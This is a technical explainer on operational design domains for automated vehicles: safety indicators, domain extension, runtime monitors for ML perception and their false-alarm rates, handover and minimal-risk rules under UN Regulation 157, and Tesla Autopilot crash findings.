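The new model is better overall, but its validity envelope no longer includes light rain, while the ODD still does. A developer who looked only at the last row would miss this and release the model. The developer could retrain the model again, keep the old one or take light rain out of the ODD until the problem is solved. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 requires developers to mitigate the risks of software updates and to consider whether the measurements they use to monitor safety also need updating.

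### Safety performance indicators

Those measurements, which UL calls safety performance indicators, are its main answer to the fourth premise. An indicator is a metric with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the developer has to respond. The table gives an invented indicator for each premise.

| Premise | Indicator | Threshold |
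|---|---|---|
| Description is adequate | objects or road users that the ODD doesn't mention | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| Safe inside | hard braking with nothing ahead | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| Stays inside or leaves safely | randomly reviewed moments outside the domain that the monitor missed | 1 in 10,000 |
| Remains true | increase in misses in any one weather category after an update | 10% |

The third indicator estimates q, which takes much less work to measure than h_in. If reviewers look at 30,000 randomly chosen moments from the fleet's recordings and find no undetected exit, they can be about 95% confident that q is below 1 in 10,000. At a minute each, the review takes 500 hours, whereas measuring h_in takes 30 million hours of driving. The estimate relies on the recordings showing whether the vehicle was outside its domain, and they may not show black ice.

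UL distinguishes lagging indicators, which count events such as crashes, from leading indicators, which are meant to predict them. All four in the table are leading. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL doesn't accept lagging indicators alone, and highly recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators with what later happens. They describe several possible responses to a violation:

- revise the safety case or its indicators;
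- restrict operation, by lowering speeds, shrinking the geofence or grounding the fleet;
- change the system, including its software and training data.

The time available to respond to a newly found weakness depends on the size of the fleet. If the weakness leads to a serious crash once every 100,000 hours of driving, ten cars that each drive 20 hours a day will have one every 500 days on average. A fleet of 3,000 will have one in less than two days, so grounding it may be the only response that is fast enough.

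Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, also list objections to the approach. An indicator can stay within its threshold while its claim is false. A safety case is too large for every claim to have an indicator. In an open environment, perhaps no set of indicators is sufficient, and a response may come too late. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves. One check is for losses that happened although no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold, which would reveal a missing indicator, but only after the harm. A second check is for cases in which an indicator for a high-level claim crosses its threshold but none of those below it does, which could reveal the gap earlier, for example after a near miss. They present this as initial work and support it with a reasoned argument, not with results from a fleet.

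The third edition of UL 4600 added a more precise definition of one preferred form of indicator, along with material on autonomous trucks and on how a vehicle should behave after an incident. ISO/TS 5083 also has a chapter on operation that covers field monitoring and change management. The specification exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025, and ISO marked it for revision that December.

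### Extending the domain

Many developers start with a small ODD and enlarge it later. ISO/TS 5083 ties a safety case to a given environment, so a new environment strictly needs a new case. Repeating all the work would be expensive, and *ODD Change Management*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes a method for limiting how much must be repeated. The paper distinguishes three kinds of extension: gradually expanding a service, moving to another region (such as from Japan to Europe) and moving to another field (such as from a warehouse to a public road). A move to another field may bring different regulations as well as different conditions.

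The method has three main steps:

1. Engineers build a model of the environment and link each element to the hazard analyses, requirements and tests that depend on it.
2. They relate the old and new environments through shared abstract concepts. For example, warehouse workers and pedestrians both count as "Humans at Risk", so engineers can see which requirements for one may apply to the other.
3. An algorithm follows the links from each changed element and lists the parts of the safety work that need attention.

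Fraunhofer IESE has built a prototype and says it has used its approaches in industry projects, but its account is partly an advertisement for its services and gives no figures for the work saved. The algorithm also depends on someone having recorded the links. If nobody recorded that the emergency-stop procedure assumes a hard shoulder, the algorithm won't list that procedure when the developer adds roads without one to the domain.

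Suppose the developer of the motorway feature wants to allow tunnels. The developer can organise the work by the four premises. For the first, the ODD needs new attributes, such as tunnel length, lighting and the distance between lay-bys. For the second, the developer has to test tunnels in combination with the conditions already in the domain. If the domain has ten attributes with four values each, a fifth value for one of them adds 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations, but only 9 × 4 = 36 new pairs of values, which four well-chosen drives can cover. Some pairs will need careful thought, since a car may leave a dark tunnel into low sun or a dry tunnel onto a wet road.

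This saving applies only if the system itself stays the same. If the developer retrains the perception software on images from tunnels, the validity envelope may also move on open roads, as it did for light rain in the table above. The developer then has to repeat the tests across the old domain too.

The third premise changes most. Satellite positioning may fail in a tunnel, so a monitor that uses it to locate the car needs another source of position. The car may also have no safe place to stop. But a tunnel entrance is no longer an exit from the domain, so the car leaves the domain less often. Extending a domain can therefore reduce the total risk even if the added conditions are harder. In the illustrative sum, if h_in rose from 1.0 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ but q fell by half, the total would fall from 2.0 to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

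For the fourth premise, the developer could add indicators specific to tunnels, with thresholds strict enough to stop the extension before many cars depend on it, and open only a few tunnels at first. A few tunnels would yield little data, so to detect a rare problem the developer would have to either wait longer or open more tunnels before knowing whether they are safe.

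## Checking at runtime whether the system is inside its domain

The domain monitor largely determines how long a vehicle spends outside its domain undetected. Checking a speed limit only requires reading the speedometer, but checking a limit on rain or on the kinds of road user requires a measurement that the car may not have. Even a perfect domain monitor would not catch a failure inside the written domain, such as mistaking shiny cracks for lane lines, so engineers also use other kinds of monitor.

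### Three kinds of monitor

In April 2026, Mathieu Dario and four colleagues sorted the existing methods into three kinds in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the declared conditions hold. It usually applies fixed rules to data from other sensors, such as satellite positioning, so engineers can verify it much like ordinary software.
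- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. It runs before the model processes the input.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that the model is getting an input wrong, using the model's internal values or its outputs. The model scope is the set of inputs that the model handles correctly.

The model scope resembles the validity envelope, but it applies to one component and one input at a time. Nobody can write it down, because that would require knowing the correct answer for every possible input.

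Many methods presented as out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors use the network's internal values or its confidence. Dario and colleagues classify these as out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors, because an alarm could mean either that the input was unusual or that the model made an error on an ordinary one.

An unusual input isn't always dangerous. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) illustrates this with a standard test problem in which a controller keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Changing the physical parameters gives the controller states unlike those it was trained on, but the pole doesn't necessarily fall. Out-of-distribution detection and safety monitoring therefore have different goals.

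Some OMS monitors check whether a model's outputs are consistent over time, for example whether an object's label keeps changing. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system had changed the woman's label twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car still had room to stop. A consistency monitor could have raised an alarm then, even though the car was within all of Uber's written limits. Whether that alarm would have been useful depends on how often labels also change twice for harmless objects, such as a roadside bush.

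### Testing the monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their written domain had four conditions: the runway has its distinctive markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway is visible, and the weather is clear in daylight. The cone sets ranges for six numbers, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a descent angle of 2.2° to 3.8°.

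The images were synthetic views from Google Earth Studio, taken from LARD, a public data set for this task. Of the 12,212 training images, 64% were inside the cone. Dario and colleagues discarded the rest, then trained a small version of the YOLOv5 detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five other runways. They kept all images of each runway in one group because images of the same runway are too similar for a fair check.

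The three monitors worked in sequence:

1. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the cone. It did not check the weather, because the data set has no weather information.
2. The OOD monitor computed four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of these was more extreme than nearly all the training images.
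3. The OMS monitor recorded the network's internal values for correct detections in training, sorted them into groups and drew a box around each group. At runtime, it rejected detections whose values fell outside the boxes.

The main test used 2,212 images of 79 new runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew its outline too inaccurately. The table gives percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from these results, shows how many errors a monitor would have caught by rejecting the same number of images at random.

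| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

The three monitors together caught about half the errors. Dario and colleagues stress that the combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the monitors catch different errors. But the ODD and OOD monitors did barely better than chance on these images, while the OMS monitor did about twice as well. Among the images that passed all three, the network was wrong on 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

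This is a harsh way to judge the ODD monitor. If an aircraft is too high and the network still finds the runway, the monitor is right to report that the aircraft has left its domain, but this counts against it in the table. The result does show that leaving the cone was a poor predictor of failure for this network. The researchers also judged each image on its own, whereas a real landing system would see many images of the same runway.

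A second test used the same images with blur, fog, noise and other defects added at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor could not detect these defects because the recorded position and attitude did not change. The written domain excludes fog, but nothing on board measured it. The table gives some results, again as percentages of all images.

| Defect | Network errors | Caught by OOD monitor | Caught by OMS monitor | Correct results rejected by OOD monitor |
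|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, large | 81.6 | 81.6 | 4.7 | 18.4 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1 | 42.1 | 9.4 | 57.9 |
| Fog, medium | 26.1 | 19.9 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 13.4 |

In the first two rows, the OOD monitor caught every error only because it rejected every image. That is reasonable for large amounts of noise, since the network was wrong on four images out of five. Rejecting 79% of the images in medium fog is less reasonable, since the network was right on 74% of them. With frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, the network made almost twice as many errors as on clean images, but the four image properties changed too little for the monitor to catch most of those errors.

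The OMS monitor caught few errors on damaged images. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the fact that whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the values the monitor reads from it. They therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the OMS monitor on the rest. They conclude that all three monitors reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

### What a car can observe

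A domain monitor can only check conditions that the vehicle can measure. In the table for the invented motorway feature, some conditions are much harder to check than others.

| Condition | How the car can check it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time, location, own speed | clock, satellite positioning, wheel sensors | little, except in places such as tunnels |
| Rainfall | rain sensor on the windscreen | spray from lorries looks like rain |
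| Visibility | the farthest objects that the sensors detect | an empty road offers nothing to detect |
| Both lane lines detected 50 m ahead | lane detection software | the software may be following cracks |
| Only listed road users | object detector | the detector may have no label for anything else |

The car has to estimate rainfall from a proxy, something it can measure that usually varies with the rain. A windscreen sensor measures water on the glass, but the domain limits the rate of rainfall at the ground. If a car drives twice as fast through the same rain, an upright surface at its front collects about twice as much water, so the software has to correct for speed. Rain matters partly because it makes the road slippery and harder to see, and a proxy may miss those effects. For example, the road can stay wet for an hour after the sensor is dry.

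The last row has a problem that a better sensor may not solve. Suppose the detector can label objects only as cars, vans, lorries, buses or motorcycles. It will give a horse-drawn cart one of these labels, perhaps "van", or not detect it at all. In either case, the monitor finds only listed road users and reports that the car is inside its domain. Because the check relies on the detector's output, the detector's error makes the check pass.

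A developer can reduce this dependence. Lidar can measure an object's size and speed without identifying it, so the monitor could raise an alarm when an object's shape doesn't fit its label. The detector could also have an "unknown" category, although it would need training on examples of unknown things. A second sensor helps most if it fails at different times from the first. If a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of unusual objects and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.25%, but in thick fog both may fail at once.

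The alternative is to leave conditions the system can't observe out of the monitor and cover them indirectly. For example, the law bans horse-drawn carts from motorways, so checking that the vehicle is on a motorway rules out most encounters with them. The safety case then has to assume that people obey the ban and that animals stay off the motorway, which is not always true.

### Learning a boundary from simulated runs

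Another way to avoid the problem is to define the domain in terms of what the vehicle can observe. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) connected the analysis of a learned system before release with its monitoring in use in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*. In 2022, Torfah, Sanjit Seshia and others published a method for learning a domain that a system can monitor. Cluitmans (2025) restates the method and tries a variant in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by one of the method's developers.

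The method has six steps:

1. Engineers state a safety requirement that software can check, such as "the car never leaves its lane". They also choose the features that the monitor may use. A simulator provides the exact position of every car, but a real car wouldn't have it, so they leave it out.
2. They describe the range of situations in Scenic, a programming language for driving scenarios, and a program samples many situations from that description.
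3. A simulator runs the system in each situation. The system can be a black box, because nobody needs to look inside the neural network.
4. Software checks whether each run met the requirement, and labels short sequences of observations according to whether a violation followed within a chosen time, called the prediction horizon.
5. A learning algorithm fits a classifier, such as a decision tree, that takes a sequence of observations and decides whether to raise an alarm.
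6. Engineers test the classifier on new runs. They add its missed violations and false alarms to the training data and fit it again, until its error is acceptable.

Suppose the horizon is three seconds and the car leaves its lane 20 seconds into a simulated run. Sequences of observations that end between 17 and 20 seconds are labelled as outside the domain, and earlier ones as inside. The horizon has to be long enough for the car to complete its response to an alarm, because with a one-second horizon the car may brake and still crash.

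The method defines "ODD" differently from SAE International. A sequence of observations is inside the learned domain if the requirement will hold for the whole horizon whenever the system sees that sequence. The learned domain depends on what the system does, not on what its maker intended, so in the terms used here it is an estimate of the validity envelope, V. This monitor could therefore raise an alarm while a car is well inside its written domain. The feature with the shiny cracks needs a monitor that can do this.

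"Whenever" makes the definition strict. If a camera can't distinguish wet roads from icy ones, and the car would skid only on ice, wet roads are also outside the domain, because the car would skid on some roads that look the same. If the engineers add a thermometer reading to the features, most wet roads come back into the domain. A fitted classifier is less strict than the definition. If only one in 200 of the simulated roads that look wet is icy, it will probably classify them all as safe.

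The error of the finished monitor can be bounded with standard statistics. To estimate its error rate to within ε with a confidence of 1 − δ, the number of independent test runs needed is at most

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An estimate accurate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 runs, which is feasible in a simulator. The estimate applies only to situations like those the Scenic program describes. If the program omits black ice, the monitor can pass all 18,400 runs and still fail to detect it. Observations from the same run are not independent, so each run should count only once.

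### Monitors that vote, and monitors that choose

A single fitted monitor may be inaccurate by chance, so in 2023 Torfah, Seshia and others studied groups of monitors. Cluitmans describes these as decision trees that decide by majority vote or by choosing the least risky option. If each monitor is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, a majority of five 0.9% and a majority of eleven 0.03%. But monitors trained in the same simulator on the same features will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement is smaller. Voting also can't detect black ice if none of the monitors receives temperature readings.

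Cluitmans tested the decision trees on three scenarios in which a moving car has to avoid a parked one. After an alarm, the car simply braked. In the simplest scenario, the monitor nearly eliminated collisions without raising alarms too often. In the more complex ones, the trees fit the training runs too closely and raised far more alarms than there were collisions to prevent. Cluitmans could not count false alarms directly, because once a car has braked, nobody can see whether it would have crashed. The thesis instead compares the share of runs with an alarm and the share with a collision. Both are needed because a monitor could prevent collisions by always raising an alarm, which would make it useless.

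This line of work continued with *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty* (Junges, Seshia and Torfah, 2024). *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) cites that paper and the earlier ones on learned domains. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying learned systems component by component, cites the 2022 method.

*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a car with several learned controllers, each good in different conditions, such as sunset or heavy rain. The monitor estimates how likely each controller is to violate the requirement in the current weather, light, type of road and distance to other road users, and picks the one with the lowest risk. If even that risk is too high, it switches to a slow but safe controller.

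Training takes place in a simulator. In each round, the algorithm picks the controller and conditions about which it is most uncertain, runs them and records whether the requirement held. This needs far fewer runs than trying everything. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove that the gap between the learned monitor and the best possible one, after T rounds, is at most some constant times

√(log(T)² / T).

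Increasing the number of rounds from 1,000 to 100,000 shrinks this bound about sixfold. The proof assumes that the logarithm of the odds of a violation is a weighted sum of the conditions. This assumption fails if, for example, rain is dangerous only at night and the conditions have no separate entry for the combination.

In a test with 15 specialised controllers, a weighted average of their outputs violated the requirement in more than half of the runs in a steering task, and in almost 90% in a task with pedestrians and other cars. When up to 30% unnecessary switches to the safe controller were allowed, the monitor met the requirement in up to 80% of runs in the first task and 70% in the second. It still failed in at least one run in five, which is far too many for a real road, although the experiment deliberately used one-sided controllers. The monitor also couldn't reliably distinguish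 heavy rain at noon from heavy rain at sunset. This did little harm because the two controllers performed almost equally well in both conditions, but it shows how much a learned monitor depends on its features.

### Combining the conditions with the model's uncertainty

A monitor can return a score instead of a yes or no. In July 2025, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance proposed a confidence score for their valet-parking object detector in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*.

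To build the score, they start with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, and work backwards through a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to cause it. They attach conditions to each event. Rain, fog, snow, light, the angle of the sun and the car's speed affect whether the car detects the pedestrian, and the road surface affects whether it can stop. They divide each condition into numerical ranges. Fog, for example, has five levels of severity, the worst with visibility below 60 metres.

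They then turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node has a probability that depends on the nodes leading into it. It combines three kinds of information:

- how well the training data cover the relevant situations, measured by the share of the data that show them;
- how uncertain the model is, which they estimate by running it repeatedly on the same image with random parts switched off and seeing how much its answers vary;
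- how adequate the testing was.

At runtime, the car enters the conditions it has detected, and the network computes the probability that the detector is working properly.

A confidence score can show a drop in reliability while the system is still inside its written domain. Suppose a car's detector is reliable only if its training data are adequate and the model is certain. In clear weather, the probabilities of these two conditions might be 0.95 and 0.9, and the confidence score is their product, about 0.86. In rain, they might be 0.6 and 0.8, which gives a score of 0.48. If the written domain allows rain, an ODD monitor would report "inside" in both cases, but the car could use the lower score to slow down before it reaches any written limit.

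The weak point is the source of the numbers. Experts supply most of the initial probabilities, though simulation data can update them. The measure of data coverage would count 300 images of one pedestrian in the rain the same as images of 300 different pedestrians. The car also has to detect the weather correctly, because once it detects rain, the network gives rain a probability of 1. If the car's estimated probability of rain is only 70%, a more careful score in the example would be 0.7 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.86, or about 0.59.

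Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use decision trees on simulated runs to refine the boundaries of the domain, as Cluitmans does for alarms. Some of their published rules contradict each other. One rule puts a car in poor light at 60 kilometres per hour outside the domain, but the next puts it inside if there is little rain. The first rule was probably meant to stop at 57 kilometres per hour. A person checking the rules would soon notice the contradiction, but a monitor that applied them in order might not detect it. The researchers demonstrated the confidence score in a driving simulator, where a script changed the weather, and gave no figures for its accuracy or false alarms. It is therefore still unknown whether a low score predicts errors on a real road.

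### Why so many alarms are false

Accuracy figures for monitors can be misleading, because vehicles are inside their domain almost all the time. Suppose that 1% of moments are outside the domain. The monitor has a sensitivity of 95%, which means that it raises an alarm in 95% of those moments, and a specificity of 99%, which means that it stays silent in 99% of the others. Out of 100,000 moments:

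- 1,000 are outside the domain, and the monitor raises an alarm in 950 of them;
- 99,000 are inside the domain, and the monitor raises an alarm in 990 of them.

Only 950 of the 1,940 alarms are true, or about 49%. In general, if b is the share of moments outside the domain, the share of alarms that are true is

(b × sensitivity) / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)).

The result depends heavily on b.

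| Share of moments outside the domain | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

If a vehicle leaves its domain once every 100 hours for six minutes, it is outside for 0.1% of the time, and more than nine in ten of the monitor's alarms are false. In a test where half of the situations were outside the domain, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. A developer who reports results from such a test should also report how common exits are on the road.

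Monitors also check very often. A monitor that checks once a second with a specificity of 99% would raise about 36 false alarms per hour. To raise only one every 100 hours, it would need a specificity of 99.9997%, or one false alarm in 360,000 checks.

### The price of a false alarm

Every alarm has to lead to some response, such as asking the driver to take over or stopping the car, and the response has its own risks. In the safety case example, we assumed that one stop in 100,000 leads to a serious crash. One false alarm per hour that ended in a stop would then add 10⁻⁵ serious crashes per hour, a hundred times the target of 10⁻⁷. Even one such alarm every 100 hours would add 10⁻⁷ per hour, which equals the entire target.

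Whether to act on an alarm therefore depends on how likely it is to be true. With the earlier figure of 10⁻³ serious failures per hour outside the domain, a vehicle that continues for six minutes outside it has a risk of 10⁻⁴. A stop has a risk of 10⁻⁵, whether or not the alarm is true, so stopping is safer only if the alarm has more than about a 10% chance of being true. In the example, that chance is well above the threshold when 1% of moments are outside the domain, but below it when 0.1% are. In the second case, a car that stopped at every alarm would be slightly less safe than one that ignored them all. The numbers are invented, but the comparison applies to any monitor. A less risky response, such as slowing down, would lower the threshold.

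A driver who has taken over 20 times because of false alarms may respond slowly to the next request or stop using the feature. False alarms also led Uber's engineers to delay emergency braking in its test cars by one second.

The usual remedy is to wait for more evidence. If the monitor with 99% specificity has to raise an alarm at three checks in a row, and its errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm at any point falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. The chance of detecting a real exit falls only from 95% at one check to 86% at three in a row, and later checks will catch most of the exits missed. But a car at 60 kilometres per hour travels about 50 metres during the wait. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because glare that causes a false alarm in one second will probably still be there in the next.

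*Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes a more refined version for OOD detection. For each new input, the detector computes several p-values, p₁ to p_N. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be small when the input is unlike the training data. It combines them into a score,

M = ∫₀¹ (ε × p₁^(ε−1)) × … × (ε × p_N^(ε−1)) dε.

If five p-values are all 0.5, M is about 0.3, and if they are all 0.05, it is about 34. A second step, called a cumulative sum, tracks M over successive inputs and raises an alarm only when M is consistently large. A long run of mildly odd images can therefore trigger the alarm, but one odd image has little effect. This suits gradual changes, such as a camera getting dirty, but the detector would probably be too slow if a child ran into the road.

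## What happens when a vehicle leaves its domain

An alarm from a domain monitor is only useful if the vehicle or a person then responds safely. At Level 3 a person usually has to act, and at Level 4 the system does.

### Handing over to a driver

When a Level 3 feature reaches the edge of its ODD, it issues a request to intervene. SAE International gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that meets a crash scene it can't handle. The user takes the wheel, steers around the scene and drives on, so the car never needs to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE also expects users to react without a request to obvious faults, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side.

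If the user doesn't respond, J3016 doesn't oblige the feature to do anything more. The car may have a failure mitigation strategy, such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on, but SAE treats this as a function of the vehicle and leaves it out of the taxonomy. The law is stricter. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) prescribes this sequence for Level 3 motorway systems:

1. The system demands a handover with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It also shuts off any film or game on the car's own displays.
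2. After four seconds at most, the warning escalates.
3. Meanwhile the system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it.
4. If the driver hasn't taken over, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, at the earliest ten seconds after the demand. It normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and stops in the least risky place it can reach.
5. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver can't reactivate it without restarting the engine.

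After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre without waiting. These rules are from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists several amendments that countries and industry bodies proposed during 2025.

The system also has to confirm that the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, from the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver and demands a handover within 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep, whom J3016 still counts as "fallback-ready", should therefore receive a demand within about 45 seconds.

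### Ten seconds at motorway speed

At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), a car travels 300 metres in ten seconds. Suppose the system first detects a fog bank 100 metres ahead and demands a handover immediately. The car enters the fog after 3.3 seconds. If the driver uses the full ten seconds, the car travels the other 200 metres in fog. If nobody takes over, braking at 4 m/s² adds

30² / (2 × 4) = 112.5 metres.

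The table repeats the sum for other speeds and compares it with the shortest forward detection range that the regulation accepts.

| Speed | Ten-second handover | Stop at 4 m/s² | Total | Minimum detection range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
| 108 km/h | 300 m | 113 m | 413 m | 106 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

At 70 kilometres per hour and above, the required detection range is close to the distance a car needs to brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. A system that meets the requirement can therefore stop for an obstacle but can't complete a handover before reaching it.

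The United Nations regulation distinguishes planned events, such as the motorway exit on the car's route, from unplanned ones, such as bad weather, roadworks or missing lane lines. For a planned event, the system has to demand a handover early enough that the car could stop before reaching it, which at 30 metres per second means at least 413 metres ahead. For an unplanned event, it only has to demand a handover once it detects the event. In the fog example, the system therefore has to keep driving outside its declared conditions for almost seven seconds, and for longer if it has to stop the car itself. J3016 also allows a system to leave its ODD temporarily during the fallback.

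A manufacturer needs a margin between the written domain, D, and the validity envelope, V. If the system drives acceptably down to a visibility of 100 metres, an ODD limit of 200 metres gives it time to hand over while the fog thickens. A limit of 100 metres leaves no margin, though it accurately describes the system's ability. The margin helps little in a sudden fog bank, where visibility may drop from several kilometres to 50 metres within one second of driving.

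Slowing down helps more. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² as soon as it detects the fog, it has slowed to 36 km/h when it enters the bank five seconds later. A driver who takes over ten seconds after detection is then 50 metres into the fog at that speed, compared with 200 metres in at 108 km/h without braking. But a lorry following too closely might hit the car from behind. It would be better to know about the fog sooner, for example from a weather service or from cars ahead, because the system could then treat it as a planned event.

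### When a brief lapse counts as an exit

The calculation assumes that the system requests a handover as soon as a condition fails. In J3016's example of faded lane lines, the system instead keeps driving over a short stretch of worn paint and determines when the lapse has lasted long enough to request a handover.

The system can't know how long a lapse will last, so it has to wait before asking the driver to take over. If the software tolerates two seconds without lane lines, a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres before it asks and 300 more during the handover. If it didn't wait, the car would ask for help at every worn patch of lane markings, and the driver might start to ignore the requests.

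The regulation seems to allow less discretion. The system has to demand a handover immediately if road or weather conditions no longer allow operation, and the regulation lists missing lane markings as an unplanned event. But the manufacturer declares which situations trigger a demand, so it could presumably define the trigger as lines that have been missing for two seconds. Declaring this tolerance is better than hiding it in the software, because the approval authority can then question it.

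### Stopping without a driver

A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition itself. What this involves depends on the fault, the road and the traffic. The car may pull onto the shoulder and call for help, return to its depot, or stop in its lane. It may also drive on slowly for a while in limp-home mode. SAE allows a Level 4 car to offer control to a passenger in the driver's seat, but the passenger can ignore the offer. The vehicle may also have a separate function that stops it wherever it is if a catastrophic fault disables the system.

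A minimal risk condition isn't necessarily safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* distinguishes it from a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. Stopping on a motorway may be a car's best remaining option and still leave it in serious danger. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

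Their paper also describes a gap in the usual plan for difficult places. When a robotaxi reaches roadworks outside its ODD, a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't control the car, and the automated system is somewhere it was never designed to drive. Under J3016, leaving the domain triggers fallback, but this car left before the connection failed, so no new exit occurs. The researchers propose that a vehicle should only go where a dedicated onboard system can bring it to an adequate minimal risk condition without the operator. The ODD would then depend on where the car can stop safely, and a company could no longer extend it just by hiring remote staff.

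### Narrowing the domain after a fault

A car with a broken sensor may not have to stop at once. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the car keep a version of its ODD in software and shrink it to match its remaining abilities. If current conditions are still inside the smaller domain, the car continues. If they aren't, it changes something, such as its speed, or goes to a minimal risk condition.

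Suppose a motorway car that can normally drive at 130 kilometres per hour loses its long-range radar, and can now detect obstacles only 60 metres ahead. The UN regulation's detection table allows 80 kilometres per hour with that range. The car could therefore lower its speed limit to 80 and drive to the next exit. If c stands for the remaining abilities and V_c for the conditions in which a car with those abilities performs as required, the restricted domain is

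D_c = D ∩ V_c.

Under SAE's definition, D doesn't change when a radar breaks, because the maker's design intention hasn't changed. Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, instead defines the ODD as the domain in which the vehicle can operate safely, so a fault does shrink it. Calling D_c a runtime restriction avoids the conflict between the two definitions.

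The benefit depends on how well the developer knows V_c. Using the illustrative figure from earlier sections, one stop in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) leads to a serious crash. If the car drives for another 20 minutes at ten times its normal failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the risk is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, roughly thirty times lower than the risk of stopping. If the developer has misjudged V_c and the real rate is 10⁻³ per hour, the risk is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, roughly thirty times higher than the risk of stopping. The car also has to diagnose its fault correctly. Ten components that can each work or fail give 1,024 combinations, and the developer has to choose a restriction for each or find rules that cover them.

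Colwell implemented the approach on the university's research vehicle to show that it is viable, and called the results promising. This is evidence that the software can be built, but finding out whether it reduces crashes would require a fleet. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), which reviews later studies, supports the general idea. It concludes that engineers shouldn't treat a car after a fault as simply working or not working, because after some faults it needs to keep driving in a limited way and after others it only needs to reach a stop, and the two cases require different backup equipment.

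### Limits that only the manual enforced

Level 2 features don't have to check whether they are inside their domain. The consequences are clearest in crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to motorways and other limited-access roads, but Autopilot also worked on this highway, which had crossing traffic.

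In its 2017 report, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. On 1 March 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry on a similar road in Delray Beach, Florida, and the car's driver also died. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. It listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to its design conditions as a contributing factor. It also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, for having no way to check whether manufacturers build in such safeguards.

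Tesla replied that ODD limits don't apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where to use it. This is close to how J3016 assigns roles. But J3016 only describes who has which role, and it gives no reason why a car that has a map and can determine its position should let a driver use automatic steering on a road that the manual excludes.

Enforcing the limit wouldn't have prevented every crash. In March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane and into a barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The manual recommended using Autopilot on that type of road, so the system failed within its written limits.

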